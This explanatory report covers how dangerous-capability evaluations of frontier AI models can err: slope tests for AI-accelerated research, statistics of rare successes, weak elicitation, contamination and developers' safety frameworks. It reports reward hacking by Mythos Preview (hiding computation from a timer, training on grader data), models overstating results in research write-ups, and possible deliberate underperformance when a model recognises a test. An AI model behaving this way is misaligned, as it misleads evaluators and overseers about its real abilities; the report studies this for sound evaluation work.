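The index works best where there are many benchmarks of suitable difficulty. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's position on the scale was uncertain. The choice of benchmarks also matters because abilities don't always improve together. A collection with more coding tests, for instance, would favour a model that was especially good at coding.

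### Fitting two lines

Once every model has a score, Anthropic plots the scores against time, using only models that scored higher than all of its earlier ones, and looks for a bend. It picks one of these models as a breakpoint, then fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later scores. Each line's slope is measured in points gained per year. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled.

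Anthropic repeated the test using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest is just under a doubling, and the highest would mean more than four years of progress in one year.

A made-up example shows why the results can differ so much. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the first five score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, a steady gain of 10 points a year. The sixth scores 130. If the later line starts at the fifth model, it covers only two models and rises by 20 points a year, which gives a ratio of 2. If it starts at the fourth, the best-fitting line rises by 15 points a year, and the ratio is 1.5. If it starts at the third, the line rises by 13 points a year, and the ratio is 1.3.

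The table also shows what would happen if a different choice of benchmarks moved the sixth model's score by three points.

| Later line starts at | Sixth model scores 127 | Sixth model scores 130 | Sixth model scores 133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth model | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Fourth model | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Third model | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

All nine ratios come from the same five earlier scores. An error of three points is also realistic. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 162, with a 95% confidence interval from 158 to 169.

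The original method's designers tested it on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). The designers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Anthropic's version may have a different error rate, but it also depends on a small number of models.

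Applied to real models from several companies, the method showed a bend in April 2024, when progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. The paper links the faster pace to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A bend would be a transition marker for AI-driven acceleration only if nothing else could cause one, but a new technique evidently can.

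### Why Anthropic did not blame AI for the bend

Anthropic accepted that its trend line had bent upwards with Mythos Preview, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic says that human researchers made the advances behind the improvement. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. This would be the best of the four reasons if outsiders could check it. Anthropic gave some external reviewers more detail but says it cannot publish the evidence because doing so would reveal sensitive research.

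Another reason is that the test can detect a model's effect on research only after a delay. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, and only earlier models could have helped with that work. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear in the scores of later models.

That is correct, but by the same reasoning, the absence of a bend at Mythos Preview could not have shown that the model was below the threshold, which makes the test less reassuring. The company started using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, so any acceleration would have begun well before the index could detect it.

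Anthropic also argues that AI speeds up overall progress less than it raises researchers' productivity. Its technical staff estimated how many times more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4. The company calculated that this gain would less than double the pace of progress, partly because researchers still need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times as large.

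These figures allow a rough estimate of the actual speed-up. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to some fixed power. If a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the pace, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. METR later said it suspected the staff had overestimated their gains, which would make the speed-up smaller. But the power could change if AI began to take over whole projects, so the estimate is of little use for much more capable models.

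Finally, early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be exaggerated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that its investigation was biased, since it checked only claims that the model had done something impressive. It would have missed any contributions from the model that employees had overlooked or forgotten.

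Together, these reasons make it fairly likely that people caused most of the bend. The reasons about productivity and exaggerated discoveries are also some evidence about Mythos Preview's own contribution, which the slope could not yet show. Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### The index after Mythos Preview

Scores from later models could show whether the bend was a single jump or a lasting acceleration. In the made-up example, suppose the seventh and eighth models score 135 and 140, so progress is back to 10 points a year. With the later line still starting at the fifth model, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1.3. If they score 140 and 150 instead, the ratio stays at 2. Two more models are enough to distinguish the two cases, provided their scores are accurate.

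The table gives the scores that Anthropic published in September 2026 for three later models. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 by definition.

| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

Anthropic reads these scores as a single jump. The new models are about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview was, so the line seems to have moved up without becoming steeper. This fits the claim that a particular human advance caused the jump. However, the intervals overlap so much that the scores are also consistent with a moderate acceleration or a slowdown.

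Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered its models up to 15 July and rated the risk from automated research as low. The company was less confident than in earlier reports because the timed tasks had become too easy and it saw early signs of a possible acceleration. Readers cannot assess those signs well because Anthropic removed many of its internal measures from the public version.

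The Risk Report also says that Anthropic believes its use of recent AI models has been a key factor in sustaining the current rate of progress. This complicates the slope test. Anthropic had treated the index as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress has not accelerated, AI cannot have accelerated it. That doesn't follow if progress would otherwise have slowed.

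Suppose discoveries became so much harder that, without AI, progress would fall to half its old pace. AI that doubled the pace would restore the old one, and the index would show a straight line. Whether this would cross the threshold depends on what the doubling is measured against. Progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the company would not be making two years of progress in one. The threshold would be clearer if it specified the comparison.

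If METR was right in October 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at roughly twice its earlier pace, then the acceleration is already about as large as the second condition requires. The remaining question is how much of it AI caused, and this is the part of Anthropic's argument that depends most on unpublished evidence.

### Tests of original research

Evaluators can test the first condition more directly by giving a model a question that researchers have answered but not published. The model cannot find the answer online or remember it from its training data, so it has to work it out.

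Outside testers tried this with an early version of Mythos Preview. It rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement what Mythos Preview found. The model had little time for experiments and might have done better with more.

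This was impressive, but Anthropic notes that the task may have suited AI unusually well because it was clearly defined and gave the model quick feedback on whether an idea worked. Even so, the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Those weaknesses and a lack of time kept it from finding the last insight.

The models did worse on later tests of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

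The gain from a training method is measurable, but the model must also have an idea worth testing, so a clear score does not by itself make a research problem easy for AI. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

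Reporting how much of a human improvement a model achieves is more informative than a pass or fail, because it can show later models getting closer. But a task can test originality only until models learn the solution. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task without fully solving it, and they already knew of the human method. Evaluators who want to track progress will keep needing new, unpublished discoveries to test models on.

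### Asking for a whole paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most open-ended of these tests, asking agents to do an entire research project. They worked with the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that analyses tables have changed in character.

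For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days, $3,000 in model credit and access to powerful chips. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

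The agents were bad at deciding what to do. Both started with reasonable ideas, some close to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after small and weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent studying tables tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer compared to proving a general claim by example.

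More time or money would probably not have helped much, since neither agent spent even half of its credit for using the model. The agents also got plenty of criticism on their drafts from an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the research itself.

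Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer that can recognise good research could be used to train better research agents. But both papers reviewed in the experiment were bad, so the results cannot show whether the reviewer recognises good work or simply rejects everything.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsher than usual. That probably didn't change the outcome, because the papers were also too long for the conference and hard to read. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. But neither model was the strongest available for long, and the team plans to test newer ones.

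A failure on this test is good evidence that a model cannot replace a whole research staff. It is weaker evidence about the second condition, because nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions. If most progress comes from improving known methods against clear measures, models that cannot write a good paper might still speed it up a great deal.

METR found the same unevenness when it tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to Anthropic, the model did particularly well on a version of the competition to train a small language model quickly. It remained below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement, including an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that it would noticeably speed up the people working on them.

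### Counting automated tasks

Instead of looking for one sign, evaluators can divide the research process into parts. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that researchers at a frontier AI company do, and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far it thinks current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings over time would show which tasks AI was taking over, even if no one could yet say it had replaced a researcher.

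The share of tasks that AI can do may be a poor guide to the overall speed-up. Suppose AI instantly did all the tasks that take up 70% of a project's time. People would still need as long as before for the other 30%, so the project could go at most 3.3 times as fast. If the automated tasks took up only 20% of the time, the limit would be 1.25 times. Evaluators would therefore also have to measure how long each task takes and identify which tasks delay the others.

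## False negatives and false positives

A false negative occurs when a model above a capability threshold fails the test for it, and a false positive occurs when a model below the threshold passes. False negatives are usually worse, because the developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

### How much one result proves

A test's sensitivity is the share of models above the threshold that pass it. Its specificity is the share of models below the threshold that fail it. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and that 10% of models like the one under test are above the threshold. The table shows the expected test results for 1,000 such models.

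| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Below the threshold | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 105 models that pass, 60 are above the threshold, so a pass raises the probability that a model is above it from 10% to about 57%. Of the 895 that fail, 40 are above the threshold, so a fail lowers the probability only to about 4.5%, nearly half the original risk. The developer can still truthfully announce that its model failed a test for a dangerous capability.

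The probability after a pass also depends on the starting estimate. If only 1% of such models were above the threshold, a pass would raise the probability to just 11%, so most passes would be false positives.

A second failure would lower the 4.5% to about 1.9%, but only if the two tests miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons. If the model failed the first time because of a poor scaffold, it will probably fail again with the same scaffold, so evaluators learn more from a second test if they change the setup.

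A sensitivity of 60% seems a fair assumption, because *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that the tests of the time were generally not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

### Rare successes

If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, the upper limit on its true success rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*. For 30 attempts, the limit is 9.5%. According to *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 trials without a success to show that a rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

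Low success rates matter because an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. An evaluator who stopped after 30 tries would see no success 55% of the time.

In early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. If the true rate was 2 in 300, a test with 30 attempts would have had no successes 82% of the time. The two successes were a useful early warning, because Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months later, could produce such attacks reliably in a version of the test without some of the browser's defences.

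The formula assumes the attempts are independent and resemble the situations the model will face in use. Developers' published figures often don't meet these assumptions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives three examples. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, Anthropic counted tasks on which a model had 30 attempts each, and in a report on Google's Gemini, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. Thirty failures at one task are good evidence about that task but weak evidence about others. A model with a published score of 0% may still have succeeded occasionally, since 2 successes in 500 attempts round to 0%.

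*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful outputs. The same arithmetic applies to tests for dangerous skills. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If it gives none in 520 prompts, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

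Running more trials is an expensive solution. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a test brings out the harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failure on that test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the lower pair of rates. Evaluators with a limited budget should usually spend it on a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

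Evaluators can also get more information from each trial. Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models process billions a day. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still have a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated this chance for each query in a small test, took the ten highest values, and fitted a line that predicts how the highest value grows with the number of queries.

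In one study, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem that the small test did not reveal directly. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the ones in the test, and a determined attacker will look for queries that don't.

### Weak elicitation

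More attempts don't help if something in the setup holds the model back every time. In Anthropic's kernel task, for example, an experimental scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's speed-up from 190-fold to 427-fold. The first result was just below the mark for eight hours of expert work. The second was well above the mark for 40 hours and exceeded Mythos Preview's result with the standard scaffold. An evaluator who had only the first result would have ranked Opus 4.6 below its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which reached 252-fold.

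Simple mistakes can have the same effect. Anthropic found a bug in its tests that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context, even if they could handle a million. It retested Opus 4.6 and reported that the new scores did not change its conclusions. It also found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

In 2024 Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated the models' abilities. The company deserves credit for publishing these errors, and developers that publish less have probably made similar ones.

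A model may also fail because it gets stuck on a bad approach. In the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising bugs. After reading a few transcripts, the company suspected that Sonnet had recognised these bugs as the best candidates but couldn't exploit them. Without them, it explored the other bugs more thoroughly. An attacker with some skill could have told it to move on, so the lower score understated how much Sonnet could help such an attacker.

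Limits on time and computing power are another common cause of false negatives. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased average scores by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The extra tokens made almost no difference on a medical benchmark and a programming benchmark.

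Newer models generally made better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the others. If evaluators keep the same small budget from year to year, they may therefore underestimate each generation by more than the last. In separate hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores were too low.

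These gains depend partly on a generous scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right, which nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the threat. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks.

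Finally, a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, in which case its failure is not evidence that it lacks the skill.

### Other routes and later improvements

A model can be genuinely unable to do what a test requires and still be dangerous in another way. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, but acknowledged that a model might dramatically speed up research through a few narrow skills without replacing them.

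Anthropic considers this unlikely. So much talent and computing power already go into improving models that the narrow skills would have to be extreme to make a dramatic difference, and it expects its staff would notice them. That expectation is plausible for a company that uses the model every day, but an outside evaluator with a general test of research ability could easily miss such skills.

A correct result can also become wrong later. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements to finished models, such as added tools, better prompts and scaffolds. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any further training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.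 Many people besides the developer can therefore make a model more capable than it was during testing.

Developers know about the problem but don't always explain how they allow for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for its description of how the developer factors such improvements into its assessments.

Relying on published research adds a further delay. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined more than 18,000 papers that evaluated language models. The typical paper tested a model about 10 points behind the best public model of the time on Epoch AI's capability index, or about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That lag was growing by about 4 points a year. Around half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

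Most of the papers did not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the typical gap was only 3.5 points. Even this smaller gap is a good reason to check which model a paper tested before concluding that AI cannot do something.

### How late a warning may come

Evaluators who miss a crossing at first may still detect it in a later, more capable model. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this detection lag mathematically. It places every AI system on a single scale of danger and gives the tests a detection rate *k* that can vary along the scale. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected.

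If *k* is constant, the chance that the tests have not detected the crossing by the time AI systems are *d* units past the threshold is e<sup>−*kd*</sup>. At one unit past the threshold, this chance is about 14% if *k* is 2 and about 61% if *k* is 0.5.

The main example has a threshold of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The lower part of the table is for the case where evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6, so *k* falls to 0.1 there. The lag is measured in units of danger, and only for crossings that evaluators eventually detect.

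| Tests | Average lag | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout (*k* = 2) | 0.5 | Almost 0% |
| Weak throughout (*k* = 0.5) | 1.5 | 8% |
| Strong up to level 6, then few | Just under 0.5 | 9% |
| Weak up to level 6, then few | 1.3 | 41% |

If AI systems became one unit more dangerous every three months, an average lag of 1.5 units would mean a warning four and a half months late. The average can also be misleading. When tests are weak, having few of them above level 6 makes the average lag slightly shorter, but only because evaluators never detect many of the crossings they would otherwise have detected late.

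Evaluators need tests for abilities well above the threshold as well as just below it. But if they put all their effort into detecting when a model crosses the threshold, they may not see the danger rising beforehand, and will have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers.

The percentages are only illustrative. The model omits false positives and treats danger as a single quantity. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to infer detection rates from real evaluations. The model's most useful lesson is that a good record of detecting mild dangers does not guarantee detection of severe ones.

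The testing schedule also delays detection. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. The longer interval should reduce false negatives in each round, but it leaves more time for progress between rounds. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they roughly triple in six months.

A badly worded threshold can prevent a warning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a proposed threshold for faster AI progress that is triggered only when a company's latest model shows progress of at least five times the baseline rate and at least three months have passed since its previous model. Suppose the baseline is 10 points a year and a company releases a model every two months, each 10 points better than the last. Progress is 60 points a year, six times the baseline, but the releases are too close together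 to trigger the threshold. The suggested fix is to compare each model with one at least three months older. In this example, the company would compare models four months apart, and the 20-point gain would trigger the threshold.

### The mirror test

Psychologists who study animals have struggled with false negatives for decades. In 1970 Gordon Gallup put red marks on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees and gave them a mirror after they woke. They touched the marks, which they could see only in the mirror, and many researchers took this as evidence that chimpanzees recognise themselves.

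An animal can fail the mirror test for reasons unrelated to self-recognition. Dogs usually fail, but they depend much more on smell than on sight, so a mirror may be the wrong way to test them. Some animals may see the mark and not care about it. Others may avoid the mirror because they treat a direct stare as a threat.

A test can also miss an ability because of its equipment. Asian elephants failed an early version of the mirror self-recognition test that used fairly small mirrors outside their enclosure. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants a mirror taller than they were, which they could approach and touch, and one passed. Elephants had not become more intelligent in between. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score rose without new training after OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

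Evaluators can check for this kind of problem with a control task. If a model fails a hacking test, they can give it an easy task that uses the same tools, instructions and answer format. If it fails that too, the setup is probably at fault, and the first failure is weak evidence about its hacking skill. Refusals are a rough counterpart to a lack of motivation, and evaluators should count them separately from failed attempts.

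The mirror test has also produced disputed positives. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at spots on their own bodies and, separately, to use a mirror to find spots on a wall. The pigeons then used a mirror to locate a spot on their bodies that they couldn't see directly. Few people concluded that pigeons have the same self-awareness as chimpanzees, because the pigeons' training in each part of the test offered a simpler explanation.

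### Contamination and training for the test

A language model can gain a similar advantage unintentionally through contamination, when a test's questions or answers are in its training data. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 30% of the questions and can work out 40% of the rest. It will score 58% on the test, but would score only 40% on new questions. If the cut-off is 50%, contamination produces a false positive.

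Contamination is hard to prevent because many benchmarks reuse existing data, and testing can itself expose the questions to models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model has already seen the questions. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies that used ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in roughly a year.

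As with ARC-AGI-3, keeping the questions private does not rule out training on similar material. Evaluators can check for this by changing the format while keeping the difficulty the same. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model had mostly learned the format.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a related difficulty, the gaming problem, in their work on whether AI systems have feelings. A language model's training text is full of examples of the behaviour that people treat as a sign of feeling, so the model can reproduce it. Researchers add to the material a model can imitate when they write about their criteria.

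False positives are less of a problem for dangerous capabilities, since a program that breaks into a computer is a real attack however the model learned to write it. The risk is greater when graders judge how convincing an answer looks. A confident plan for an experiment may impress a grader and still fail in the laboratory, so evaluators should test the result itself whenever they safely can.

### Cheating on the test

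A model can also get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic found two new examples when it tested Mythos Preview. In the first, the model had to make language-model training faster. It found a function that the timer did not cover and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed part only looked up the result. In the second, the model had to forecast a series of numbers. It found the data that the grader would use to score the forecasts and trained its forecasting program on that data.

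Anthropic excluded runs with problems like these and had people check every top-scoring run. This is a sensible safeguard, but it removes only the cheating that someone recognises. Because the cheating was new, a checker looking only for known tricks might have missed it.

Cheating remains relevant even when evaluators exclude the run, because finding a gap in a timer requires some skill, although not the skill the test was meant to measure. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on whether it treated cheating as failure, excluded it or counted it as success. The safest practice is to report the score without the cheating and describe the cheating separately.

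### Whether the test measures the right ability

Even an honest score on new questions can mislead if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and almost all had at least one weakness. Some of the results were:

- 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
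- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 27% chose at least some of their questions because they were easy to obtain.
- 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Such weaknesses can cause errors in both directions. Bean and colleagues cite a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that does well may still struggle with larger ones. On the other hand, 21% of the benchmarks required a particular answer format, which can itself be hard for a model. A model that solved the problem but got the format wrong might look less capable than it was.

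The review covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024, not the private tests that developers now use for dangerous capabilities. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But when developers publish few details about their tests, outsiders have little reason to assume that those tests are better.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes two ways to check a test against others. A test's results should be similar to those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and distinguishable from those of tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For example, scores on a hacking test should correlate more strongly with scores on other hacking tests than with scores on history questions. The second check is difficult for language models because their scores on very different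 benchmarks tend to rise together, so a supposed hacking test may mostly measure general ability.

Running many tests makes false positives more likely. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with 95% specificity, a model below every threshold has a 64% chance of passing at least one. Anthropic reports the highest score among several versions of a model for its automated biology tests. This reduces the risk of a false negative, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

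### Choosing a cut-off

Since both kinds of error are unavoidable, evaluators have to decide which one to risk more. Suppose missing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The developer should then treat the model as dangerous whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%.

In the first example, the probability was still 4.5% after a fail. The developer should therefore add safeguards whether the model passes or fails, so the test doesn't affect the decision. A fail would change the decision only if the test's sensitivity were at least 83% instead of 60%.

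Evaluators can often raise sensitivity by lowering the score that counts as a pass, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose models below the threshold score 40 on average and models above it score 60, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The table again assumes that 10% of models are above the threshold and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which counts as 1.

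| Cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 31% | 7% | 1.60 |
| 50 | 16% | 16% | 0.94 |
| 45 | 7% | 31% | 0.61 |
| 40 | 2% | 50% | 0.56 |
| 35 | 0.6% | 69% | 0.65 |

The best cut-off is about 41, close to the average score of a safe model. A cut-off of 50, halfway between the average scores of safe and dangerous models, is slightly worse than skipping the test and treating every model as dangerous, which would give a loss of 0.90 per model.

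Nobody knows how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive, and people disagree about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar disagreement over which companies need audits. Some people would rather accept needless audits of low-risk companies, while others would rather accept that some dangerous ones escape proper scrutiny. A developer that states the ratio it assumes at least lets others see what its cut-off implies.

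Besides triggering unnecessary safeguards, false alarms may lead people to stop taking alarms seriously. With a cut-off of 40, only about 18% of alarms are correct. Bova and colleagues warn that developers may dismiss early warnings as false positives, especially when a deadline is near, and then work on justifying the dismissal. If staff ignored one alarm in five, the share of dangerous models that slipped through would rise from 2% to 22%. The average cost would rise to 1.45, higher than with a cut-off of 50 and staff who respond to every alarm.

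Evaluators can reduce this problem by using a cheap test with a low cut-off first, then giving the models it flags a more careful test. If the second test had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the two together would miss about 7% of dangerous models and flag 5% of safe ones. The average cost would fall to 0.40, not counting the extra testing. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated errors. If both tests used the same leaked questions, the second would clear few of the safe models that the first had flagged because of contamination.

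## How developers turn test results into decisions

In 2023, leading AI companies planned to strengthen safeguards when their models reached preset levels of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still define such levels, but they now treat test scores as one input in judging whether a model has reached them.

### Anthropic's preset levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model could help someone make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to move from ASL-2 to ASL-3, which required better protection against misuse and theft. The company defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

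Anthropic also hoped to use the thresholds to persuade others. If one of its models became able to support the production of biological weapons, the company would strengthen its own safeguards and use its evidence to urge governments and competitors to act too. This plan needed a rule-in test good enough to convince outsiders.

By February 2026 Anthropic had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its biology results were in the "zone of ambiguity" between low and high risk. When the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. But its uncertainty made a weak case for other developers to do the same, because persuading a competitor takes much better evidence than justifying a precaution at one's own expense.

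The threshold for automated AI research became ambiguous too. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the decision to publish did not depend on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

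Anthropic could also change its own rules. In May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been sensible, but a commitment is less binding if the developer can relax it just as it takes effect.

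### Version 3 and its revisions

Version 3, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had concluded that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards it had in mind for the higher levels. It cites a RAND report that describes security good enough to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

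The new policy requires two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for safety work, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how the models' abilities, possible threats and safeguards relate to one another, and estimates the overall risk. So a high score on a biology test may be compatible with a low risk estimate if the safeguards are strong enough.

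Anthropic revised the policy three times in the next three months. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for accelerating AI research, because readers had found its wording ambiguous. It also stated that Anthropic could pause development even when the policy did not require it to. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

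Version 3 gives outsiders less to hold Anthropic to. The company describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them. It argues that promises it could not keep alone would have helped nobody. That is reasonable for defences against the most capable states, but less so for goals like central record-keeping, which a company can achieve on its own. Outside review could make up for some of the lost accountability, although it was not yet required for Anthropic's models when version 3 came out.

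### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below in every area once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or below. The company called these levels speculative.

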